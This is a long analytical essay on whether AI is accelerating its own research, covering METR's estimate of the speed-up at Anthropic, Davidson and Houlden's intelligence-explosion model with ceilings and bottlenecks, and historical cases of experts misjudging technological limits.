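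The measurements don't settle which case is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 from a decade of data on four AI developers. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computation. They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models of the time, so that each experiment needs more computation as models grow. The estimate fell to about zero. Labour and computation grew together at these companies, so the data contain little information about what would happen if only one of them grew.

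How much computation AI research needs may also change as AI takes over more of the work. Better researchers can use less by choosing more informative experiments, catching errors before a run starts and learning more from small models, but they eventually have to test a method at full size.

The same reasoning applies within research labour. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case where programming and other work can't replace each other at all. If researchers used to spend half their time programming, even instantaneous programming would at most double their output, because they could only double the time they spend on other work. Code beyond twice the original amount would contribute little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the example shows why the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of research speed.

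### Has AI research sped up?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that AI progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the present pace. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

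A simple model converts his estimate into a speed. Suppose each 1 per cent of progress in AI leads to a further f per cent because better AI speeds up research. The feedback sustains itself once f reaches 1, and below that it multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − f). If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, f is 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up close to this for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

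Anthropic's estimates were already higher. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true factor as plausible. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that Anthropic published with the model, gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

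METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

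Other ways of analysing the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index measures tasks that are easy to check. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

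The estimate relies partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. This helps explain how Naam could see no acceleration six weeks before METR reported a doubling.

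Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The missing parts include the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside readers cannot check the finding that no bottleneck is in sight. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

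Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR, which had access to both versions of the August risk report, judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

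### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even a true 12-fold increase in labour would speed up research only about 3.9-fold under Greenblatt's formula if computation stayed the same.

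METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli objects that faster growth in computation for experiments may have been. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more computation to match. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed with labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and computation grow together, each only has to double, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share gives AI 44 per cent of the speed-up, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

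AI arguably caused the rest indirectly, by making the extra chips worth buying, but the difference still matters for a forecast. Developers can copy AI researchers cheaply, but they have to pay for chips and wait for them. If nearly half of the speed-up depends on more computation, a halt in spending would slow research even while AI kept improving.

AI's share of the extra speed also determines how far METR's result contradicts Naam's. If AI provided 80 per cent of the extra speed, it raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate. In the simple feedback model, that gives an f of 0.4, at least twice Naam's estimate but still well short of 1. With a share of 44 per cent, f is about 0.2, the top of his range. Both calculations assume that the present pace is the long-run pace. A single jump, such as the arrival of the first really useful coding assistants, could double the pace for a year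 or two even if feedback were much weaker.

thezvi reads the same report as a sign that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The main measurement can't support that by itself, because it compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate since. Two averages show that progress became faster, but not whether it was still accelerating at the end. METR sees a significant risk that it will accelerate further, because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns. A better test of self-sustaining feedback would be whether the pace kept rising while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed constant. Anthropic was expanding during the period METR studied, so its record does not provide that test.

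## How an assumed limit changes a forecast

Even an accurate measurement of the current pace of AI progress reveals little about where progress will end. Forecasters have to assume a limit, and two people with the same data can reach very different forecasts because they assumed different limits.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the proportional growth rate at level A is lower than its initial value by a fraction A/K. At level 10, a ceiling of 1,000 lowers the rate by 1 per cent, and a ceiling of a million lowers it by 0.001 per cent. To distinguish the two, a forecaster would have to measure growth to within about 1 per cent. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic was far less precise than that.

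A higher ceiling gives no more warning that growth is about to level off. If growth starts at tenfold a year, a slowdown of 10 per cent appears only about a year before the halfway point, whether the ceiling is 1,000 or a million.

This result depends on the shape of the curve. On a Gompertz curve, another standard description of growth that levels off, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. Going from level 1 to level 10 covers a third of the distance if the ceiling is 1,000 and a sixth if it is a million, so growth would have slowed by 33 or 17 per cent respectively. Someone who knew that AI followed this curve could therefore estimate the ceiling early, but nobody knows which curve AI follows, and tighter budgets could also cause a slowdown of that size.

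### Distance divided by speed

The simplest forecast divides the distance to the limit by the speed of progress. For software, Forethought estimates this distance at 12 OOMs, and Davidson and Houlden build up a range of 6 to 16 OOMs from comparisons with the brain. The table shows how many years it would take to cover each distance if progress continued at a constant rate until it reached the limit.

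| Yearly improvement in software | 6 OOMs | 12 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 13 years | 25 years | 34 years |
| 6 times | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| 10 times | 6 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 60 times | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |

All four rates are within the range of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates close to the lowest rate. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Another group put the rate at about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 4. The rate of 6 is intermediate and fits *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might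 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At those rates, 12 OOMs would last between 7 and 40 years. The uncertainty about speed changes that time by a factor of nearly 6, compared with less than 3 for the uncertainty about distance, which ranges from 6 to 16 OOMs.

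The speed of software progress also determines whether a ten-year forecast needs a limit. If software improves by a factor of 3 each year, it gains 4.8 OOMs in ten years and reaches none of the limits in the table. At a factor of 60 each year, it would gain nearly 18 OOMs, so all the limits would matter.

The shortest times in the table are probably too short, because they use MIRI's rate for *catch-up* progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to match an ability that some model already has. One way to catch up is to train a small model on the outputs of a better one. The Epoch AI review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. This method can't produce an ability that no model has yet, whereas the 6 to 16 OOMs refer to getting more ability out of the same computation.

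Some software improvements also depend on the growth of training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If training runs stopped growing, part of the measured progress would stop too, and reaching the limit would take longer. Both estimates of the distance to the limit start from future systems, so the years in the table aren't counted from today.

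### A growth model with a ceiling

A constant rate makes no sense if AI takes over AI research, because better AI would then speed up its own improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI could become dramatically more capable in this way on existing hardware. Davidson and Houlden developed the argument into a model that starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. Leaving out constants that only set the units, its equations are

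dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)

R = L^α C^(1−α)

L = S

S is the level of software. A doubling of S means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. R is research input, which combines labour L with computation for experiments C. Labour grows with S because AI does the research, while C stays constant. The exponents have the following meanings:

- λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way.
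- α is the weight of labour relative to computation.
- β measures how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.

Combining the equations, the relative growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα−β). Davidson and Houlden define

r = λα/β,

which is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2 and each doubling of software initially raises the pace by 3.5 per cent.

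Davidson and Houlden reach the value of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because software would have moved closer to its limit before the model starts. They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 possible.

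With r above 1 and no ceiling, S would become infinite in a finite time. The model prevents this by subtracting the same amount from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀, acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction

1 − 1/r₀

of the distance in orders of magnitude. For r₀ = 1.2 this is one sixth. Like the Gompertz curve, the model has the ceiling slow progress from the beginning.

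### What the falling r does

The rule for r has a larger effect than the ceiling itself. The next table shows a typical run, in which r starts at 1.2 and full automation immediately raises software progress to 8 times its recent pace. Davidson and Houlden treat one OOM as one year of recent AI progress. They attribute half of that progress to software, which doubles every three months, so one OOM corresponds to eight doublings of software. The last column shows what would happen if r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the ceiling.

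| Ceiling | Acceleration ends after | Highest pace, relative to the start | Progress in the first year | Progress in the first year with r fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOM | 1.16 times | 3.3 OOMs | 6 OOMs (ceiling reached in 9 months) |
| 10 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs | 1.28 times | 4.2 OOMs | 10 OOMs (10 months) |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 1.48 times | 5.1 OOMs | 16 OOMs (11 months) |

If r, the returns to software research, falls as software approaches its ceiling, raising that ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) adds less than 2 OOMs to the first year's progress, whereas it adds all 10 if r stays fixed. No data favour either assumption. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls, and write that their rule "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse far from the limit, perhaps because many improvements require enormous experiments, or they might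 not fall until software is within one OOM of it.

The starting value of r also matters more than the ceiling. With a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away, acceleration ends after 1.7 OOMs if r starts at 1.2, after 5.8 if it starts at 2.4, and after 7.2 if it starts at 3.6. If r starts below 1, progress slows from the beginning, however high the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 40 per cent that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, their estimates are about 20 per cent for one year and about 10 per cent for four months.

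The one-year results depend surprisingly little on r. Three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, fitting this into one year would take a speed-up of at least 6. Davidson and Houlden draw the speed-up from 2 to 32 on a logarithmic scale, so 60 per cent of draws are high enough. Ten years of overall progress would take a speed-up of at least 20, which 17 per cent of draws reach. The model's headline probabilities are close to these figures, which assume no feedback and no ceiling, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or reach the ceiling.

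The four-month results do depend on acceleration. At a constant pace, three years of progress would fit into four months in only 21 per cent of draws, and ten years would not fit in any.

The fall in r therefore mainly slows progress. If r stayed at 1.2, even a typical run would make ten years of progress in about ten months, provided the ceiling was at least that high. The figure of 20 per cent for ten years would then be far too low.

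The model also draws the ceiling and r independently at random, although by its own rule, a nearer ceiling means that r has fallen further by the time AI automates research. If r is 1.7 today and software advances 3 OOMs before then, r should start at 1.13 for a ceiling 6 OOMs beyond that point and at 1.43 for one 16 OOMs beyond it. Acceleration would then end after 0.7 OOMs with the nearer ceiling and 4.8 with the farther one, instead of 1.0 and 2.7. A consistent version of the model is therefore more sensitive to the ceiling than the published one.

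One variant comes closer to this. It starts before full automation, with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, and assumes that AI speeds up research gradually. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, while the probability of three years of progress in the same time hardly changes.

### An explosion that runs out of chips

A software explosion could also end long before reaching any ceiling. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI researchers would soon run short of computation for experiments. They point out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They write that if the elasticity between research labour and computation were the same, a software explosion would end after less than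 one order of magnitude of improvement.

The formula for research speed from the previous section helps explain why. With an elasticity of 0.7 and constant computation, no amount of labour can raise the speed above 6.4 times today's. Davidson and Houlden start with 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, and it already gives 5.5 times today's speed. Adding more AI researchers could raise the speed by only another 16 per cent, while research would keep getting harder.

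Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, at which labour can always make up for missing computation. The two forecasts therefore differ mostly because of one assumption about experiments, and the height of the ceiling matters little. Erdil and Barnett admit that they know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, and manufacturing is a distant comparison. They also note that programming tools have already automated much of researchers' work without an explosion in scientific progress. This is some evidence for bottlenecks, but it can't show what full automation would do, because people still had to do the rest of the work.

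Using Erdil and Barnett's one order of magnitude as the limit of software in a model would be a mistake, because it reflects a shortage of chips, which building more chips would end. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect AI to eventually accelerate economic growth a great deal.

### Adding chips and energy

Forethought estimates how far progress could go if AI also improved the design and production of chips. In orders of magnitude, the distances simply add up:

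| What AI improves | Total distance |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | about 18 OOMs |
| Software, chip technology and chip production with energy captured on Earth | about 23 OOMs |
| The same, with the whole output of the Sun | about 32 OOMs |

These totals leave out regulation and other human constraints. They also combine steps that would take very different amounts of time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. They think accelerating progress is about 50 per cent likely with software alone, 75 per cent with chip technology as well, and 90 per cent once AI and robots also produce the chips.

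In one scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude. Better chips and more factories then start a slower explosion that eventually becomes very fast. A forecaster who assumed a low limit for software would be right about the first few years but could be wrong about the next few decades by 10 or 20 orders of magnitude.

### Arrival, peak speed and final level

A limit affects the arrival date of human-level AI only if progress reaches the limit first. Suppose human-level AI needs 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's systems have. Each year, hardware and spending together multiply compute by 3.75, and software efficiency triples. Human-level AI then arrives after 5.7 years, with software contributing 2.7 of the 6 OOMs. A software limit of 3, 12 or 30 OOMs doesn't change that date. A limit of 2 OOMs delays it to 7 years, and a limit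 of 1 OOM to 8.7 years, because hardware and spending have to supply the rest.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023), an older forecast, shows the same pattern. It estimated when AI would have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and it limited algorithmic progress to a median of about 5 orders of magnitude above the level at the time. At the model's typical rate, algorithms would have reached that limit around 2036, well after the median arrival date of 2029. The limits therefore mattered mainly for the slower runs. The probability of arrival rose from 57 per cent by 2030 to 85 per cent by 2050, but only to 91 per cent by 2100, because by then algorithms and spending had mostly reached their limits.

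Davidson and Houlden measure their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the point when AI can automate AI research, so the range doesn't affect forecasts of when AI will reach that point. Citing the low end as a reason to expect human-level AI later misreads the range.

Peak speed depends on the limit much more, but only if r is high. When r starts at 1.2, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs raises peak speed from 4.6 to 5.9 times the recent pace of overall AI progress. When r starts at 2.4, the same change raises it from 35 to about 1,300 times. Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day. They reason that developers could test some improvements within a day, and that even fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number in days. Beyond some point, then, the time needed to train models and make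 chips would set the peak speed, and a higher ceiling would only let progress continue at that speed for longer.

The final level depends directly on the limit, but even a low estimate of the limit can allow a very high final level. The lowest limit Davidson and Houlden consider is 6 orders of magnitude, and they use a guess by Ryan Greenblatt to describe what that might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as a person and are far more capable than any expert.

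Reaching the ceiling could take a long time, however. With a ceiling of 6 OOMs and r starting at 1.2, progress after 4.5 OOMs would be 57 times slower than at the start, or about a seventh of the recent pace of software progress. The explosion could therefore look finished while a 30-fold improvement was still possible.

### Cautious assumptions and best guesses

A best guess should be about as likely to be too high as too low. A forecaster making a cautious assumption deliberately picks a number above or below the best guess, because an error in that direction would do less harm. The safer direction depends on the decision. People preparing for dangerous AI might assume a high limit on its capabilities, while a company borrowing against future AI revenue might assume a low one. A forecast should not present either number as a best guess.

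Epoch AI's 2023 model calculated how much computation would be enough to train an AI system to write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from human ones. This is an upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate research with less computation. Using the bound as the best guess would have made the forecast dates too late. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by reducing the distance in orders of magnitude to five sevenths of its original value. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. The choice of five sevenths was only a judgement.

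Davidson and Houlden's forecast mixes best guesses with conservative assumptions. Their surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested that full automation would initially speed up software progress by 10 to 28 times. They chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easy improvements. Centring the same range on 15, the economic model's result, would raise the constant-pace estimate of the probability of three years of progress in one year from 60 to 83 per cent, and of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 40 per cent. They also hold computation constant, which they describe as conservative. Readers who take the 60 per cent as a best guess may therefore expect too little progress, so these choices are not cautious for anyone worried about a fast intelligence explosion.

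A low estimate of past progress can have a similar effect. Forecasters estimate r by dividing the rate at which software improves by the rate at which research effort grows. If software has improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is 2.1 times as large, and so is r. An r of 0.6, at which an explosion dies out, becomes almost 1.3, at which progress accelerates. The Epoch AI review says that overly conservative rates have made an explosion look less likely in some analyses, but that those analyses also ignored how much software progress depends on larger training runs, which made an explosion look more likely.

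Caution also accumulates when forecasters add several low estimates. Davidson and Houlden's lower figure for how far learning could improve beyond the brain, 4 OOMs, is the sum of the low values for seven sources of improvement. If each source had a 10 per cent chance of falling below its low value, and the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the total would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of falling below 4 OOMs. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same people made most of the guesses, but the sum is still much more pessimistic than any one of the low values.

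Forethought's total of 23 OOMs adds the midpoint of a guess about software to figures for chips and energy that come close to hard limits. It therefore depends too much on guesses to be an upper bound, and it is too optimistic about engineering to be a best guess. Replacing only the 6 OOMs for chips with the 2 available in current technology would lower the total to 19.

The choice of limit matters most for unlikely but extreme outcomes. If someone runs Davidson and Houlden's model with a single "safe" limit of 6 orders of magnitude, the probability of ten years of progress in one year drops from about 20 per cent to zero, because that much progress would exceed the limit. The probability of three years of progress in one year need not change much. The forecaster would have excluded the most extreme case by choosing the lowest limit in the range, but its exclusion would look like a result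 of the forecast.

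## How past estimates of limits have fared

A forecast can depend heavily on the limit it assumes, so it would help to know whether people usually estimate limits too low. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was sure they did. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints most of a chapter from Clarke's 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, in which he collected experts' mistaken claims that something was impossible.

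Clarke distinguished two kinds of mistake. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the decisive ones are still undiscovered. More careful work could prevent a failure of nerve, but forecasters can guard against a failure of imagination only by allowing for discoveries they can't predict.

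### Newcomb on flight

Clarke's most famous example of a failure of nerve is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. In an essay that he later included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he claimed that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would let people fly long distances. He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. Todayinsci dates the first version of the essay to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

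Newcomb's main argument was a law of scaling. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. This is correct, but lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine only has to fly 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that enough speed could support any weight, but he objected that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. Pilots solve this by slowing down just above the ground, so that the aircraft has very little distance to fall.

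He also thought that a wing would need a new metal, one that could form a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size comes close to the weight, but it bends. The Wrights got stiffness from the structure instead, by stretching cloth over wooden frames and bracing two wings against each other with wire. Their wings had about an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

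Birds are obvious proof that heavier-than-air flight is possible. Newcomb replied that a bird doesn't have to carry a pilot, which is sound, but better evidence was available. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered machine weighing about 11 kilograms for roughly a kilometre, and Newcomb's essay even includes a picture of "Professor Langley's air-ship". Clarke's verdict therefore seems fair. According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), Newcomb was still sceptical in September 1908, the month Wilbur Wright stayed in the air for an hour and a half.

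### Rutherford on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian's wire report, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), presents this as the end of all hope of releasing nuclear energy. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes a more careful version from the London Times. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he said that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way".

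He was right about protons. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 70 times the energy it gains from being accelerated through 250,000 volts. But at that voltage only about one proton in a billion splits a nucleus, so the experiment releases less than a ten-millionth of the energy put into it.

The broader claim needed another premise, that every reaction requires its own accelerated particle. In a chain reaction, each reaction triggers others. If it triggers k others on average, one reaction leads to a total of

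1/(1 − k)

when k is below 1, and to an ever-growing number when k is above 1. The energy spent on the first particle then hardly matters. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a reaction, carried by neutrons, soon after reading about the speech. *Nature*'s report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), calls the neutron a very powerful weapon of research on the same page as it dismisses atomic power. But nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, so this looks like a failure of imagination. The first reactor ran in 1942.

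According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin instead argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and hid his opinion because he feared a terrible new weapon. If that is true, the remark is poor evidence about how well experts estimate limits.

### Right calculations for the wrong design

Several of Clarke's other examples also contain correct calculations.

| Forecast | What was correct | What was wrong |
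|---|---|---|
| A. W. Bickerton, 1926: no projectile can reach the Moon | Nitroglycerine has a tenth of the energy per gram needed to escape the Earth | The fuel doesn't have to escape, only the payload |
| William Pickering, a few years after the first flights: aeroplanes can't race trains | The power needed rises with the cube of speed | Aeroplanes didn't keep their early shape |
| J. W. Campbell, 1941: a return trip to the Moon takes a million tons at take-off per pound of payload | Several pages of mathematics | He chose a wasteful route and far too little acceleration |
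| Lord Cherwell, 1945: very long-range rockets are impractical | Over 90 per cent of the rocket has to be fuel | A big enough rocket can still carry a bomb |

Pickering calculated that an aeroplane needing 30 horsepower at 40 miles per hour would need 470 at 100. By the same cube law, it would need 40,000 at 440 miles per hour. In 1934 an Italian seaplane, the Macchi M.C.72, reached that speed with about 3,000. The law still holds for any given shape, but engineers had found shapes with less than a tenth of the drag. Campbell's error was much larger. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton per pound, so Campbell's estimate was off by a factor of about a million.

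### Limits that held

Clarke left out the pessimists who were right. One was Patrick Gelsinger, a senior engineer at the chip maker Intel, who warned in 2001 that if trends continued, processors would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but the fastest version, released in 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

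The reason was the end of *Dennard scaling*, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor's power consumption is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink all its dimensions and its voltage by a factor s. C also falls by s, while f can rise by s, so the power falls by s². The area falls by s² too, and the heat per square millimetre stays the same. This worked for about 30 years. But at very low voltages, transistors leak too much current when they are off, a problem that the 1974 paper had already noted. Once V stopped falling, raising f as before would have multiplied the heat per square millimetre by s² with each new generation.

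The top clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose about 240-fold between 1985 and 2004 but has not doubled since. Computing power kept growing, however, because chip makers put more processors on each chip. Nvidia's H100 runs at about half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4 but performs tens of thousands of times as many operations per second.

Airliners reached their speed limit even earlier. Boeing's 707 cruised at about 600 miles per hour in 1958, and today's airliners are no faster, since drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Boeing made the 747 easy to convert for freight because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over the passengers. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic airliners. The limit was therefore an effective one, since most passengers preferred cheap tickets to higher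 speed.

Concorde is also a problem for Clarke's conclusion that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". Nobody can refute this conclusion, because any failure might mean that people did not want the thing enough. It also gives no date, which a forecaster needs.

Optimists about AI have also gotten dates wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The fastest computer then performed about 3 million operations per second. No computer reached 10¹⁵ operations per second, the usual estimate for the brain, until 2008, and even then nobody had the necessary software. Simon may still be right about what machines can do, but he badly underestimated how long it would take.

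### A correct theorem about one layer

*Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, has a reputation as the pessimistic estimate that held back neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It can't even report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights a and b, that would require

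a > t, b > t, a + b ≤ t and t ≥ 0.

The first two conditions imply that a + b is more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is also more than t, which contradicts the third condition. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, they showed that a perceptron that first combines inputs in detectors can determine whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector looks at every dot.

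These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks with more layers. Three units in two layers can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit checks that at least one input is 1, another checks that they aren't both 1, and the third checks that both conditions hold. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could help. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to many layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to test it. Many readers treated this guess as part of the proof. Interest in neural networks fell for over a decade, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an effective way to train several layers, and today's AI systems have dozens or more. Readers would make the same mistake if they applied Sikka and Sikka's limit on what a language model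 can compute in one pass to systems that reason at length or run code.

### Predictions of a scaling wall

Predictions that AI progress would soon stall became common in November 2024, when news reports described OpenAI's next large model as a disappointment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote that they had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to outside developers that July. Marcus was largely right about the returns to making models bigger, but people who inferred from this that AI would stall were wrong, because developers were already making rapid progress by training models to reason.

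Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more careful prediction that December. He said that pre-training "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet, but he expected other methods to take over. Developers still pre-train large models, so the first part hasn't come true. The second part has been more accurate, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

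Talk of AI progress hitting a wall returned when GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* recounts how Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence three months later. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a wall "a clear possibility" but an unlikely one. Later progress doesn't refute him, because someone who gives a stall a 20 per cent chance, for example, should expect no stall four times out of five.

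One test shows how quickly AI has improved since. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score was 0.5 per cent around the test's launch in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 99.9 per cent with additional software features that OpenAI had designed, but that result isn't comparable with the March score.

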